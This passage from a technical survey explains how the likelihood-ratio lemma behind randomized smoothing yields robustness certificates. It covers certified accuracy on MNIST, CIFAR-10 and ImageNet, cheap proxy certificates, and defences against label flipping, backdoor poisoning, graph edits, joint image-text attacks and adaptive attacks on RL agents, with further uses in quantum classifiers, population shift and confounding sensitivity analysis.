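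This small uncertainty removes almost all of the theoretical gain. In the earlier ImageNet example, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 inside the ball reduced the certified radius from about 111σ to less than 3.7σ. The paper's simulations for p = 0.6 show a similar effect once they include sampling error, although the radius increases with the number of samples.

The main experiments used 1,000 test images from each dataset. Each certificate used 100,000 model runs per image, and the one with two noises divided these runs between them. The table shows certified accuracy in per cent for networks trained to give consistent answers on different noisy copies of an image. The first number in each cell is for one noise and the second is for two. Both certificates use generalized Gaussian noise for prediction, and each number is the best among three noise levels.

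| Radius | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97.5 → 97.5 | 50.9 → 52.5 | 49.8 → 52.4 |
| 1.0 | 92.3 → 93.5 | 32.3 → 35.2 | 36.8 → 39.3 |
| 2.0 | 35.6 → 41.9 | 13.8 → 15.3 | 19.1 → 22.6 |
| 3.0 | 1.9 → 2.8 | 5.1 → 6.5 | 8.5 → 10.4 |

Two other training methods gave similar gains. These gains are real for a fixed number of model runs, but they come from comparing two certificates for the same kind of smoothed classifier. As the paper acknowledges, ordinary Gaussian smoothing with strong training and one measurement did as well or slightly better. The second noise mostly made up for the loss caused by the broader prediction noise.

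Training may explain part of this. In a separate test, the second noise roughly doubled the certified radii of an ImageNet network trained with ordinary Gaussian noise. Training with generalized Gaussian noise improved the one-noise certificate but made the network less reliable close to the image, where the second measurement is most useful. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* suggests designing training methods for the two-noise certificate, since existing methods favour a high class probability p.

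### Certified accuracy and cost in 2026

The experiments with extra constraints date from 2020 and 2022. Some researchers have since tried to reduce the number of model runs instead of adding measurements. Zargarbashi and colleagues tested two image classifiers on 2,048 ImageNet photographs with σ = 0.5. The first was a ResNet-50 network from Cohen and colleagues (2019). The second removed the noise with a diffusion model, then classified the image with a large vision transformer. Both full certificates used only p, with 2,000 model runs per image for the first classifier and 10,000 for the second.

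The study also tested a substitute that takes less computation, called a proxy certificate. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent. The proxy columns count correctly classified images that passed the proxy certificate.

| Radius | ResNet-50, full | Transformer, full | ResNet-50, proxy | Transformer, proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 53.6 | 55.2 | 41.7 | 47.0 |
| 0.50 | 47.6 | 51.6 | 28.0 | 34.0 |
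| 0.75 | 41.1 | 48.2 | none | none |

The study was about the computation required and used a single noise level, so these results are not the best reported. They suggest that a better base classifier can matter more than a measurement under a second noise. At radius 0.75, the newer model certifies 7 percentage points more than the older one, though its larger sample accounts for some of the difference. In the 2022 experiments, a second noise added 1 to 2 points at that radius on ImageNet.

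Some certificates avoid sampling by using networks with a proved limit on how fast their outputs change. They need only one model run and have no failure probability. The best one that Zargarbashi and colleagues list, a 2026 network called LipNeXt with 2 billion parameters, reaches 41.2% on ImageNet at radius 0.14, compared with 56.1% for the smoothed ResNet-50.

The proxy certificate runs the model on one noisy copy of the input and approves the prediction if the score for the predicted class is above a threshold. To set the threshold, the defender collects a few hundred unlabelled inputs and runs the full certificate once on each. Approving an input that the full certificate accepts is harmless, so only inputs it does not accept count as possible false approvals. The defender then chooses the lowest threshold at which false approvals are rare enough.

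The classical lemma determines how rare they must be. Suppose we want at most 5% of predictions to be both approved and changed by an attack of length r. The approval rate measured on clean inputs could rise under attack, so it must be no more than

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ).

With σ = 0.5, this is 2.7% for a radius of 0.14 and 0.08% for a radius of 0.75. The calculation also adds one imaginary false approval to the sample to allow for the new input. With 500 calibration inputs, this addition contributes 1 in 501, or 0.2%, which is already more than 0.08%, so the proxy can't approve any predictions at radius 0.75. A version that runs up to 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration input avoids this problem and approves 39% of the transformer's predictions at that radius, compared with 60% for the full certificate.

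At radius 0.14, the ResNet-50 proxy approved 56% of all predictions and the full certificate approved 70%. With the proxy, the decision takes one model run instead of 1,950, but choosing the class still takes 50, so the total falls from 2,000 to 51. Running the full certificate whenever the proxy does not approve a prediction recovers all of the full certificate's approvals and takes 829 runs on average.

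The proxy's guarantee is weaker than that of a smoothing certificate. A smoothing certificate has a small failure probability for each input, whereas the proxy's 5% is an average over inputs and possible calibration samples. Some classes may have a higher rate, and the guarantee no longer applies if future inputs come from a different source than the calibration inputs. The average guarantee held in most of the tests. At radius 0.14, the proxy approved 2.3% of inputs that the full certificate did not. This figure is an upper estimate of the proxy's errors, because the smoothed classifier may keep its answer on those inputs. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the method for uses that can tolerate occasional errors, such as checking large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate.

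## Can the same argument certify training data, graphs, text and sequences of actions?

The classical lemma works with two known distributions, q₀ before a change and q₁ after it, and with a probability function ψ whose average under q₀ we have measured. The proof holds whether z is a noisy image, a training set with randomly flipped labels, the weights of a network trained with random noise, or a graph with random edges added. ψ then covers everything that happens after the noise, including any model training.

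| What the attacker changes | Where the noise goes | Basis of the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| training labels | every training label | classical lemma, or a looser divergence bound |
| training records and the test input | training steps and the test input | classical lemma, through its dual |
| the same, with a limit on each change | choice of records, their features and labels, the test input | f-divergences |
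| edges of a graph | every possible edge | classical lemma |
| an image and its text | both | classical lemma |
| an agent's observations, step by step | every observation | adaptive version of the classical lemma |

None of these certificates uses the generalized lemma, because each relies on class probabilities under a single noise distribution. A certificate that also used class probabilities under a second distribution, for instance one with a different rate of label flips, would need it.

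### Flipped training labels

People who report legitimate emails as spam can change what a spam filter learns. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) defends against such attacks by treating training and prediction as one function of the training labels. For two classes, the method flips each label independently with probability q, trains a model on the result and uses it to classify the test input. The class probability p is the chance that a model trained this way returns the predicted class.

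Suppose an attacker changes r labels. The noise treats all the other labels identically before and after the attack, so they cancel from the likelihood ratio. Let j be the number of the r labels that have the attacker's value after the noise. The ratio is then

q₁/q₀ = ((1 − q)/q)^(2j − r).

Each of the r labels takes the attacker's value with probability q if the training set is clean and 1 − q if the attacker has changed it. The table shows the worst case for q = 0.3, r = 4 and p = 0.95.

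| Labels with the attacker's value, j | Probability, clean labels | Probability, changed labels | Ratio | Worst-case ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.240 | 0.008 | 0.03 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.412 | 0.076 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.265 | 0.265 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.076 | 0.412 | 5.4 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.008 | 0.240 | 29.6 | 0 |

The other classes have a clean probability of 0.05. In the worst case, this covers the whole last row and about half of the row above it, which leaves the predicted class with a probability of 0.53 after the attack. The certificate therefore succeeds for four flipped labels but fails for five, where the bound is 0.43.

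Rosenfeld and colleagues also give a simpler formula based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio. It certifies r flips if

r ≤ −ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q)).

In our example the right-hand side is 2.45, so the formula certifies only two flips. They report that the tight bound generally certifies about twice as many. For small q, this is because the formula requires 1 − p to be below about q^(2r)/4, while the tight bound only requires it to be below about q^r/2.

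Training thousands of models for every prediction would take far too long, so Rosenfeld and colleagues fix the features and fit only a linear classifier by least squares. Its prediction depends on a weighted sum of the training labels, whose weights can be computed without knowing the labels. A Chernoff bound, which limits how far a sum of independent random terms is likely to stray from its average, then gives a lower bound on p. This certificate needs no sampling and has no failure probability.

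In one experiment, Rosenfeld and colleagues used 1,800 training images of dogs and fish with q = 10⁻⁴, so most noisy training sets contained no flipped label. To certify 23 flips, the simple formula requires 1 − p to be below 10⁻¹⁸⁴. No sample could establish that, so the bound has to be calculated in high-precision arithmetic. They certified correct answers on 81.3% of the test images at 23 flips, whereas their attack could change more than 99% of an undefended network's answers with at most 23 flips.

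In a second test, where the task was to tell handwritten ones from sevens, flipping 4% of the labels pushed an undefended network's accuracy below chance. *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks* (Rosenfeld, 2020) reports that the smoothed classifier kept a certified accuracy of 75%. Certificates are weaker on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. Certified accuracy there dropped to 50% at 175 flips, or 0.35% of the training labels.

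A guarantee that the answer stays the same does not mean the answer is correct, but Rosenfeld considers it well suited to decisions about loans or parole, where we want to know that nobody could have forced a particular outcome by tampering with the data.

### The same problem in differential privacy

Privacy researchers study a similar pair of distributions. Suppose a hospital publishes a randomised statistic, and an observer wants to know which of two neighbouring datasets produced it. Neighbouring datasets usually differ in one person's record. Any test the observer uses has a false-alarm rate α under the first dataset and a miss rate under the second. The trade-off function gives the lowest miss rate any test can achieve at each α. A procedure satisfies f-differential privacy, defined by Dong, Roth and Su (2019), if the trade-off function of every neighbouring pair is at least f(α) at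 every α.

If ψ(z) is the probability that the test chooses the first dataset, then a false-alarm rate of α means that ∫ψq₀ = 1 − α, and the miss rate is ∫ψq₁. The best test is therefore the worst-case classifier with p = 1 − α, and f(1 − p) is a lower bound on the class probability after the change.

For Gaussian noise and a shift of length r, the trade-off function is

f(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − r/σ).

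At r = σ/2, an observer who accepts false alarms 20% of the time must miss at least 63% of the true cases, the same 0.63 that we found for a classifier with p = 0.8. Both the hospital and the classifier's defender want this number to be high, the hospital so that nobody can identify a patient and the defender so that the prediction doesn't change.

The dual problem also has a privacy version, which uses the privacy profile δ(ε), the smallest δ such that P₀(A) ≤ e^ε P₁(A) + δ for every region A. The lower bound on the class probability is the largest value over all real ε of

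e^(−ε)(p − δ(ε)),

which is the dual function D(k) with k = e^(−ε). This version is convenient when noise enters at several independent stages. The logarithms of the likelihood ratios then add up, and a computer can find the distribution of their sum by convolution.

### Backdoor attacks

In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a trigger in the training data, such as a small pattern that always appears with one label. The trained model behaves normally until someone adds the trigger to a test input. A certificate must therefore allow for changes to the training data and the test input together.

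In *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026) use the privacy profile to combine the noise from training and test time. They train with DP-SGD, a standard private method that, at each step, picks a random batch of records, shortens any gradient that exceeds a set length and adds Gaussian noise to the sum of the gradients. At test time they add Gaussian noise to the image. The certificate uses the classical lemma, with z now standing for the trained model and the noisy image together.

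Their CIFAR-10 settings show roughly how much poisoning such a certificate can cover. Each step includes each of 50,000 images with probability 0.00256, and the noise is three times the maximum gradient length. Saxena and colleagues observe that at such settings a step behaves almost like Gaussian noise with standard deviation 3/0.00256 ≈ 1,172, where each added or removed record contributes a shift of at most 1. Eight passes through the data take 3,125 steps. In this approximation, changing R records amounts to a total shift of

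R√3125/1172 ≈ 0.048R

standard deviations. With p = 0.99, the certificate covers a shift of 2.33, or about 48 records, which is 0.1% of the training set. If the attacker may also move the test image by one standard deviation of the test noise, the two shifts combine like perpendicular lengths, and about 44 records remain. But proving that p is at least 0.99 with a failure probability of 0.001 takes at least 688 trained models, even if all of them agree.

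The exact calculation treats each mix of additions and removals separately. A single function f that is valid for every mix must be convex, but the minimum of several convex curves usually isn't convex. A single f can therefore lie below all the individual trade-off functions, which makes the certificate weaker than necessary. Saxena and colleagues avoid this by computing a bound for each of R + 1 cases and taking the lowest. Their certified accuracy for DP-SGD exceeds that of an earlier analysis with Rényi divergence. They also found a mistake in that analysis, which assumed that several changed records could shift the sum of gradients no further than one could.

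A second method trains far fewer models. It divides the records into N separate buckets, trains one model on each and picks a bucket at random for each noisy prediction. If the attacker can affect R buckets and move the test image by r, the lower bound is

(1 − R/N) Φ( Φ⁻¹((p − R/N)/(1 − R/N)) − r/σ ).

Suppose N = 100, R = 10 and p = 0.9. In the worst case, all ten affected models switch from the predicted class to another, so that class's probability drops to 0.8. Moving the test image by σ/2 lowers it further to 0.69, and the certificate still succeeds.

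Neither method benefits from a limit on how much the attacker alters each training image. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, by Rose and Oprea, includes such limits. Its method draws a random subset of the training records, called a bag, and adds noise to the images and, if needed, the labels. The likelihood ratio is hard to compute because there are so many possible bags, so Rose and Oprea group the bags by the number s of poisoned records they contain. An f-divergence between two mixtures with the same weights is at most the weighted average of the divergences between their corresponding parts, so the method needs only one divergence for each s. Exact hockey-stick divergences would recover the classical bound, but this averaging can make the certificate looser.

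Bagging helps because it leaves out most of the poisoned records. Suppose an attacker moves 2% of the 13,007 training images of ones and sevens by a distance of 1 each. Together, these 260 changes move the training set by √260 ≈ 16. A bag of 100 images contains only about two of the changed images, so even if the test image also moves by 1, the total distance is about √3 ≈ 1.7.

On this task, Rose and Oprea kept more than 45% certified accuracy with 2% of the training set poisoned. An earlier defence called RAB, which adds noise to the full training set, gave only trivial results beyond 0.5%. The gain is large, but the task has only two classes, so a classifier that always returned the same digit would be certified and correct on about half of the test images. In a separate test where the attacker could also change labels, certificates covered attacks on up to 3.5% of the training set. Label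 noise improved on plain bagging only in the two-class tasks. The method also takes a lot of computation, since it requires training 10,000 models for the handwritten digits and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

### Graphs and other discrete inputs

We can describe a graph by a list of zeros and ones, with one entry for each pair of nodes showing whether an edge joins them. Adding or removing an edge then flips one entry, just as changing a label did. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Community Detection against Adversarial Structural Perturbation via Randomized Smoothing*, use this description for algorithms that divide a network into communities. Their function returns 1 if a chosen set of nodes ends up in the same community and 0 otherwise. They flip each entry at random and certify the majority answer against a limited number of changed edges. The certificate again uses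 one constraint and the classical lemma. The table for flipped labels therefore applies here too, and with q = 0.3 and p = 0.95 it gives a certificate for four changed edges.

Lee and colleagues treat inputs whose entries can take more than two values, such as pixels with 256 levels. Each entry keeps its value with probability a and otherwise takes one of the K other values, each with probability b = (1 − a)/K. If a noisy input differs from the original in u entries and from the attacked input in v entries, the likelihood ratio is

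q₁/q₀ = (a/b)^(u − v).

When the attacker changes r entries, u − v lies between −r and r, so there are at most 2r + 1 different ratios, however many entries the input has. Lee and colleagues count the inputs in each region of constant ratio and assign the predicted class to the regions in increasing order of q₁/q₀.

The predicted class usually includes only part of the last region added to it, such as 45% of the row with j = 3 in the table for flipped labels. Any inputs that make up this share give the same bound, because all inputs in a region have the same likelihood ratio.

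The bound depends on the attack only through r, so we can calculate in advance how large p must be for each r. For two values and q = 0.3, p must be above 0.786 to certify one change, 0.900 for two, 0.906 for three and 0.944 for four.

Random flips that work for labels can add too many false edges to a graph. A network of 1,000 nodes has 499,500 possible edges, so flipping each entry with probability 0.01 adds about 5,000 false edges, perhaps as many as there are real ones. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski et al., 2020) therefore uses separate probabilities for adding and deleting edges. The number of regions still grows only in proportion to the number of changed entries.

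### Images combined with text

A harmless image and a harmless sentence can be offensive together, so a safety filter must judge both at once. An attacker can alter both. Delattre and colleagues certify such a filter by adding Gaussian noise to the image and randomly changing the words. They use the classical lemma with one constraint, the probability that the filter flags the noisy pair.

Certifying the image and the text separately doesn't certify changes to both at once. Suppose that p = 0.9 and that the text is a single yes-or-no entry, which the noise flips with probability 0.3. If the attacker changes only the text, the lower bound is 0.77. If the attacker moves only the image, by one standard deviation of the noise, it is 0.61. Both bounds are above 0.5, so each change is certified on its own, but the bound for the two changes together is 0.49. Since this bound is tight, some filter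 with p = 0.9 withstands either change alone but fails when the attacker makes both.

The joint likelihood ratio is the product of the text and image ratios, so a noisy pair can have a high ratio because of its text, its image or a moderate contribution from each. The worst-case filter compares this product with one threshold, and no pair of separate thresholds for text and image gives the same region.

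To find the joint threshold, let γ(w) be the likelihood ratio of a noisy text w, and let r be the length of the image perturbation. For a given w, the image must lie in a half-space whose boundary depends on γ(w). Delattre and colleagues choose the threshold t so that

Σ q₀(w) Φ( (r²/2 + σ²(ln t − ln γ(w)))/(σr) ) = p,

where the sum runs over all noisy texts and q₀(w) is the probability of w before the attack. The probability after the attack follows from the same sum if we replace q₀(w) by q₁(w) and subtract r/σ inside Φ. The certificate is the lowest result over all permitted changes to the text.

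The image noise removes the problem of ties because each group of noisy texts now enters gradually as t rises, so exactly one t fits.

Delattre and colleagues certify that the probability of an "unsafe" verdict stays above a threshold, which can be far below one half, so the filter need not decide by majority. A lower threshold lets the certificate cover larger attacks, but the filter then flags content on weaker evidence. They also tested an alternative, which keeps random pieces of the image and text, on memes that are offensive only when the two are combined. It certified none of these memes, however large the share of pieces it kept.

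### Attackers who react at every step

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose a sequence of actions that earns a high total reward. An attacker can disturb what the agent observes at each step, choosing each disturbance after seeing the agent's previous actions. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) certify agents against such attacks in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*. They add Gaussian noise to every observation and measure how often the agent succeeds, for example by reaching a required total reward.

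If the attacker fixed all the disturbances in advance, we could join the observations into one long vector and use the ordinary Gaussian bound. But an attacker who reacts chooses the second disturbance after seeing the effects of the first step's noise. The attacked sequence then doesn't follow a Gaussian distribution around a fixed centre, and its density q₁ depends on a strategy that the defender doesn't know, so the classical lemma doesn't apply directly.

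Kumar, Levine and Feizi therefore prove an adaptive version of the classical lemma. It still has one constraint, the success probability p without an attack. If the squared lengths of all the disturbances add up to at most B², the success probability under attack is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

This is the same bound as for a single image. We can prove it by working backwards from the last step, where the attacker has only one disturbance left to choose, so the classical lemma applies.

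Now consider an earlier step and suppose that the bound holds for all later steps. Let u(z) be the probability that the agent succeeds if there are no further attacks after it receives the noisy observation z. We can replace the later steps with a single Gaussian number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and count a success when it falls below σΦ⁻¹(u(z)), which happens with probability u(z). If the attacker has a budget of b left, increasing the number by b lowers the probability of success to Φ(Φ⁻¹(u(z)) − b/σ), which is the lower bound for the later steps.

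An attacker with a budget of B who uses r at the current step has √(B² − r²) left. In the simplified problem, the attacker shifts the observation by r and the extra number by √(B² − r²). Together these make one fixed shift of length B, so the classical lemma gives the required bound. Repeating the argument for each earlier step, back to the first, proves the bound for the whole sequence.

Reacting therefore gives the attacker no advantage against the worst-case agent, whose success can depend entirely on its first observation. But the budget covers the whole sequence, so the guarantee weakens as the task gets longer. An attacker who can disturb every observation by 0.1σ has a total budget of σ after 100 steps and 2σ after 400.

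## Has the lemma been used for guarantees where no noise is added?

Yes, the lemma has been used this way, mainly for quantum classifiers and for populations that change after testing. An ordinary classifier needs added noise because x and x + δ are otherwise two separate points, and its prediction at one doesn't limit its prediction at the other. A quantum classifier's predictions are already random, so it has class probabilities without added noise. A population of test cases is itself a distribution, and the lemma can bound how much a model's error rate rises when that distribution changes.

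### Quantum classifiers

A quantum computer holds its input as a quantum state, which in the simplest case is a vector of length 1. To read out a class, the computer must measure the state, and the outcome is random even on perfect hardware. We can estimate the class probabilities by running the circuit many times on the same input, and the prediction is the most probable class. *Optimal Provable Robustness of Quantum Classification via Quantum Hypothesis Testing* (Weber, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses this built-in randomness to derive a certificate.

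In general, a matrix ρ describes the state, and a matrix M with eigenvalues between 0 and 1 describes how the classifier responds to it. The predicted class has probability Tr(Mρ), the sum of the diagonal entries of the product. However complicated the circuit is, its effect on this probability reduces to one such matrix, so M takes the place of the probability function ψ. If ρ₀ is the clean state and ρ₁ the perturbed one, the problem is:

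minimise Tr(Mρ₁) over all M with eigenvalues between 0 and 1, subject to Tr(Mρ₀) = p.

For a suitable threshold t, the worst-case M assigns the predicted class to the eigenvectors of ρ₁ − tρ₀ with negative eigenvalues and other classes to those with positive ones. Those with eigenvalue zero may get fractional values. Such matrices are called Helstrom operators, after Carl Helstrom, a pioneer of quantum hypothesis testing. The proof resembles the ordinary one. No M can make Tr(M(ρ₁ − tρ₀)) lower than the sum of the negative eigenvalues, and the Helstrom operator reaches that sum. Since every candidate has the same Tr(Mρ₀), the operator also minimises Tr(Mρ₁).

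If ρ₀ and ρ₁ are both diagonal, their diagonal entries are ordinary probabilities and we recover the classical lemma. Otherwise there is no fixed list of points to rank, because the eigenvectors change with t. The result still handles only one constraint. Testing the classifier on another known state ρ₂ would add a second linear constraint, and the same proof would work with ρ₁ − k₁ρ₀ − k₂ρ₂, but Weber and colleagues do not extend the result this way.

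When both states are single vectors, the answer has a simple geometric form. Let F be the fidelity, the squared overlap of the two vectors, which is 1 for identical states and 0 for perpendicular ones. The lowest possible probability of the predicted class is

cos²( arccos √p + arccos √F ),

or zero if the two angles add up to more than 90 degrees. The first angle separates the clean state from the direction that the classifier associates with the predicted class. In the worst case, the perturbation turns the state directly away from that direction. The bound exceeds one half when the angles add up to less than 45 degrees, which is equivalent to the condition of Weber and colleagues:

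F > 1/2 + √(p(1 − p)).

Their worked example uses a single qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, with p = 0.9, so the certificate requires a fidelity above 0.8. They consider a perturbed state 30 degrees from the clean one, which gives F = 0.75. The first angle is 18.4 degrees, the sum is 48.4 degrees, and the bound is 0.44, so the certificate fails. However, the classifier they use to illustrate a class flip is not a worst case. With the angles they print, it gives the predicted class a probability of 0.83 at the perturbed state, so its prediction does not change.

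The condition is tight when there are two classes, or when we know only the top class's probability. The paper leaves open whether the version with a separate runner-up probability is tight. The fidelity condition also holds and is tight for mixed states, which describe imperfectly prepared inputs. A simpler argument uses only how well any measurement could tell the two states apart, without requiring that measurement to match p. For p = 0.9 and two single-vector states, it requires a fidelity above 0.84, while the fidelity condition requires one above 0.8.

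Weber and colleagues also analyse the effect of adding noise. Depolarising noise replaces the state with a completely random one some of the time. This enlarges the certified region for a given class probability, but it also lowers the class probability. For example, a classifier that measures one qubit in a fixed direction might have p = 0.944 without noise. Depolarising noise at a rate of 10% reduces p to 0.9, but the required fidelity is 0.73 in both cases, so the certified region stays the same size.

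In *Experimental robustness benchmarking of quantum neural networks on a superconducting quantum processor* (2025), Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested a bound that is the same as this one when there are two classes. They ran classifiers with up to 20 qubits and searched for perturbations that changed the prediction. On ten inputs from each of two tasks, the successful attacks lowered the fidelity by only about 0.003 more than the certificate allows. But they measured fidelity on the output qubit alone. Ignoring the other qubits can only make two states look more alike, so the full states may have differed by more, and the experiment supports the bound's tightness only at the output qubit.

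A certifier who also knows the final measurement can sometimes give a stronger guarantee. Guan and Huang (2026), in *Certifying Adversarial Robustness of Quantum Classifiers under Known-Readout Query Access*, give an example with four classes in which no input state can raise the first class's probability above 0.40. They search only over outcome probabilities that respect such limits. Their certificate is never weaker than earlier ones based on probabilities alone, but it comes from convex optimisation rather than the lemma.

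### When the population changes

Suppose we test a model on one population and deploy it on another. Let z be a case, meaning an input with its correct label, and let w(z) be the density ratio, which is how many times as common the case is in deployment as in testing. We know which tested cases the model gets wrong but we don't know w, whereas earlier the classifier was the unknown.

The new error rate is the average of w(z)ℓ(z) over the tested population, where ℓ(z) is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The weights must average 1, since the new population is also a probability distribution. If we assume that w lies between 1/Λ and Λ, we can rescale it to

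ψ(z) = (w(z) − 1/Λ) / (Λ − 1/Λ),

which lies between 0 and 1 and has average 1/(Λ + 1). Maximising the error rate is then a problem for the classical lemma. In the worst case, a share 1/(Λ + 1) of the tested population gets the weight Λ, starting with the errors, and all other cases get 1/Λ.

With Λ = 2, one third of the cases get weight 2 and the others get weight 1/2. If the tested error rate is 0.1, all the errors fit into that third, and the error rate can double to 0.2. If the tested error rate is 0.5, only two thirds of the errors fit. They contribute 2/3 to the new error rate, and the remaining errors contribute 1/12, for a total of 0.75.

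*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) uses a similar reweighting with only an upper limit on the ratio, which again turns the unknown into a function with values between 0 and 1. Without the lower limit, some cases can be given zero weight. If w can be anything from 0 to 2, an error rate of 0.5 can therefore rise to 1, instead of 0.75 with the lower limit.

The generalized lemma becomes useful when we know something else about the new population. Imagine three equally large age groups with the following test results:

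| Age | 30 | 50 | 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| tested error rate | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The overall error rate is 0.3, so with Λ = 2 it can rise to 0.6. It reaches 0.6 only if every error gets weight 2. Since most errors occur at age 70, these weights would raise the average age to at least 54. If we know the average age is still 50, we can rule out an error rate of 0.6.

The average age is linear in w, so it enters as a second constraint. The worst-case weight is now 2 where

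ℓ(z) > k₁ + k₂(age − 50)/20

and 1/2 where the inequality is reversed. The multipliers are k₁ = k₂ = 1/2, so the threshold rises from 0 at age 30 to 1 at age 70. Correct cases at age 30 and errors at age 70 lie exactly on the threshold, and the constraints give them average weights of 1 and 1.5, respectively. The error rate can rise only to 0.5. If we also know that every age group keeps its share, we can apply the classical lemma within each group, and the limit drops to 0.47.

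These limits depend on Λ, which cannot be determined from the test data. *Available Guardrails* (2026) gives an example of how large real differences can be. In CLINC, a dataset of requests to digital assistants, requests that the assistant cannot handle make up 6.25% of the evaluation pool but 18.18% of the official test data. The density ratio for these requests is 2.9, so a guarantee with Λ = 2 would not cover the change. When their share was 30%, the precision of a rule chosen before the shift fell to 0.753. A guarantee would need Λ = 4.8 to cover this case, and an error rate of 0.1 could then rise to 0.48.

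In some problems, we know both distributions but not the set of cases where something goes wrong. *Parametric Scenario Optimization under Limited Data* (2019) considers decisions that must satisfy a constraint in most random scenarios. We draw scenarios from one distribution and show that the decision violates the constraint with probability at most δ. The classical lemma then gives the highest possible probability of a violation under another distribution. For example, if δ is 0.05 and both distributions are normal and differ only in their means, by half a standard deviation, the probability can rise to 0.13.

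### Hidden confounding

Reweighting also arises when we estimate the effect of a treatment without a randomised experiment. Dorn and Guo (2021), in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, use the example of union membership and wages. We want to estimate what all workers would earn as union members, but we have only the wages of actual members. The usual method gives each member the weight 1/e(X), where e(X) is the share of workers with the same measured traits X who belong to a union. If one in four workers with those traits is a member, each of these members stands for four workers.

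The estimate may be wrong if members also differ in a hidden trait, such as skill. Dorn and Guo assume that knowing this trait would change the odds of membership by at most a factor of Λ. A member's correct weight is then

1 + λ(1 − e(X))/e(X), with λ between 1/Λ and Λ.

With e(X) = 1/4 and Λ = 2, the weight can range from 2.5 to 7. *Model-assisted sensitivity analysis for treatment effects under unmeasured confounding* (2022) explains that λ is a density ratio. It compares how common a given wage would be among non-members, if they joined, with how common it is among members with the same measured traits.

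Among members with the same traits, λ must therefore average 1, which again gives us one constraint. Dorn and Guo note that this is a special case of the problem Dantzig and Wald solved. The average wage is highest when λ equals Λ above a certain quantile of wages and 1/Λ below it. For Λ = 2, the top third of wages gets the larger value. The average is lowest when the bottom third gets it instead.

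The constraint has to hold separately for every combination of traits. Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya earlier proposed a method that requires the weights to balance only overall, and Dorn and Guo show how much wider this can make the interval. In their example, half the people, chosen independently of X, receive a treatment, and each outcome is normally distributed around X with standard deviation 1. If X has mean 0 and standard deviation 3, the average outcome under treatment must lie within 0.27 of zero for Λ = 2. The earlier method gives an interval that extends more than 0.85 on both sides of zero.

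If X is continuous, there are infinitely many constraints, but Dorn and Guo prove that one is enough. Let Q(X) be the quantile at which the worst-case weight jumps. Requiring the weighted average of Q(X) to match its known average gives the same bound as imposing all the constraints. To see why, split each wage Y into Q(X) and Y − Q(X). The constraint fixes the contribution of the first part. The worst-case weights maximize the contribution of the second, because they give the largest weights to positive differences and the smallest to negative ones.

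In practice we have to estimate Q(X). Dorn and Guo also treat the case where we know the averages of a finite number of functions of X. They apply the generalized lemma directly to this case, citing a theorem of Dantzig and Wald. The threshold is a weighted sum of these functions, and the weights are the multipliers. Standard software finds them by quantile regression, which fits a line or surface with a chosen share of the data below it, such as the sloping threshold in the age example. Fitting the multipliers is therefore routine here, although it is a serious obstacle for smoothing with several noises.

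In large samples, a poor estimate of Q(X) makes the interval too wide rather than too narrow, because any function of X gives a correct constraint. The intervals are less reliable in small samples. In simulations with 500 observations and Λ = 2, intervals meant to cover the full range of possible effects 90% of the time did so 85.4% of the time, even though the quantile model was correct.

The union data cover 668 craftsmen and labourers in 1978. The ordinary estimate is that union membership raises wages by about 26% (0.23 in log wages). With Λ = 2, Dorn and Guo's method still finds a statistically significant increase, while the confidence interval from the earlier method includes zero. To judge whether Λ = 2 is large enough, they left out measured traits one at a time. Living in the South was the only trait whose omission changed any worker's estimated odds of membership by a factor of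 two or more. This makes a stronger hidden trait less plausible but does not rule one out.

The effect of union membership is the difference between two averages, one with everyone in a union and one with nobody in one. Each average has its own worst case, and Dorn and Guo construct a hidden trait that produces both at once, so the bound on the difference is also tight. *Sensitivity Analysis for Linear Estimators* (2023) extends this argument to other lower and upper limits on the weights. The lemma does not cover every assumption about hidden traits. *An average-case sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* (2022) limits the average square of a ratio of treatment probabilities, which is not linear in the weight and leads to a different optimisation problem.

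### Limiting the error of an estimate

Mohapatra and colleagues use the lemma in proving that large sampling errors in their gradient estimate are rare. They bound the average of exp(su(f − 1/2)) for every number s, where f is 1 if a noisy copy gets the predicted class and 0 otherwise, and u is the component of that copy's noise in a chosen direction.

Since f is either 0 or 1, this exponential is linear in f. They can therefore find the largest average it can have for any base classifier with a given gradient component in that direction. The single constraint involves the function uq₀, which changes sign, so they need the generalized lemma. They use the result to prove that, for N noisy copies, the error in any direction satisfies the usual tail bound for a normal variable with variance 0.61σ²/N. This bound holds for every base classifier, and their limits on the gradient's length depend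 on it.

### What is unknown in each case

The table compares these uses with ordinary smoothing.

| Use | Unknown | Known or assumed | Quantity bounded | Version of the lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| smoothed classifier | the classifier ψ | noise densities, measured facts about ψ | class probability after the perturbation, minimised | classical for one class probability, generalized for several facts |
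| quantum classifier | the matrix M | fidelity of the two states, class probability p | class probability at the perturbed state, minimised | quantum form of the classical lemma |
| changed population | the weight w | errors on tested cases, Λ | error rate, maximised | classical, or generalized with known averages |
| random scenarios | the set of violations | both distributions, δ | probability of a violation, maximised | classical |
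| hidden confounding | the weight of each treated person | outcomes, measured traits, Λ | average outcome, minimised and maximised | generalized |
| gradient estimate | the base classifier's answers | noise density, one gradient component | average of an exponential, maximised | generalized, with one constraint |
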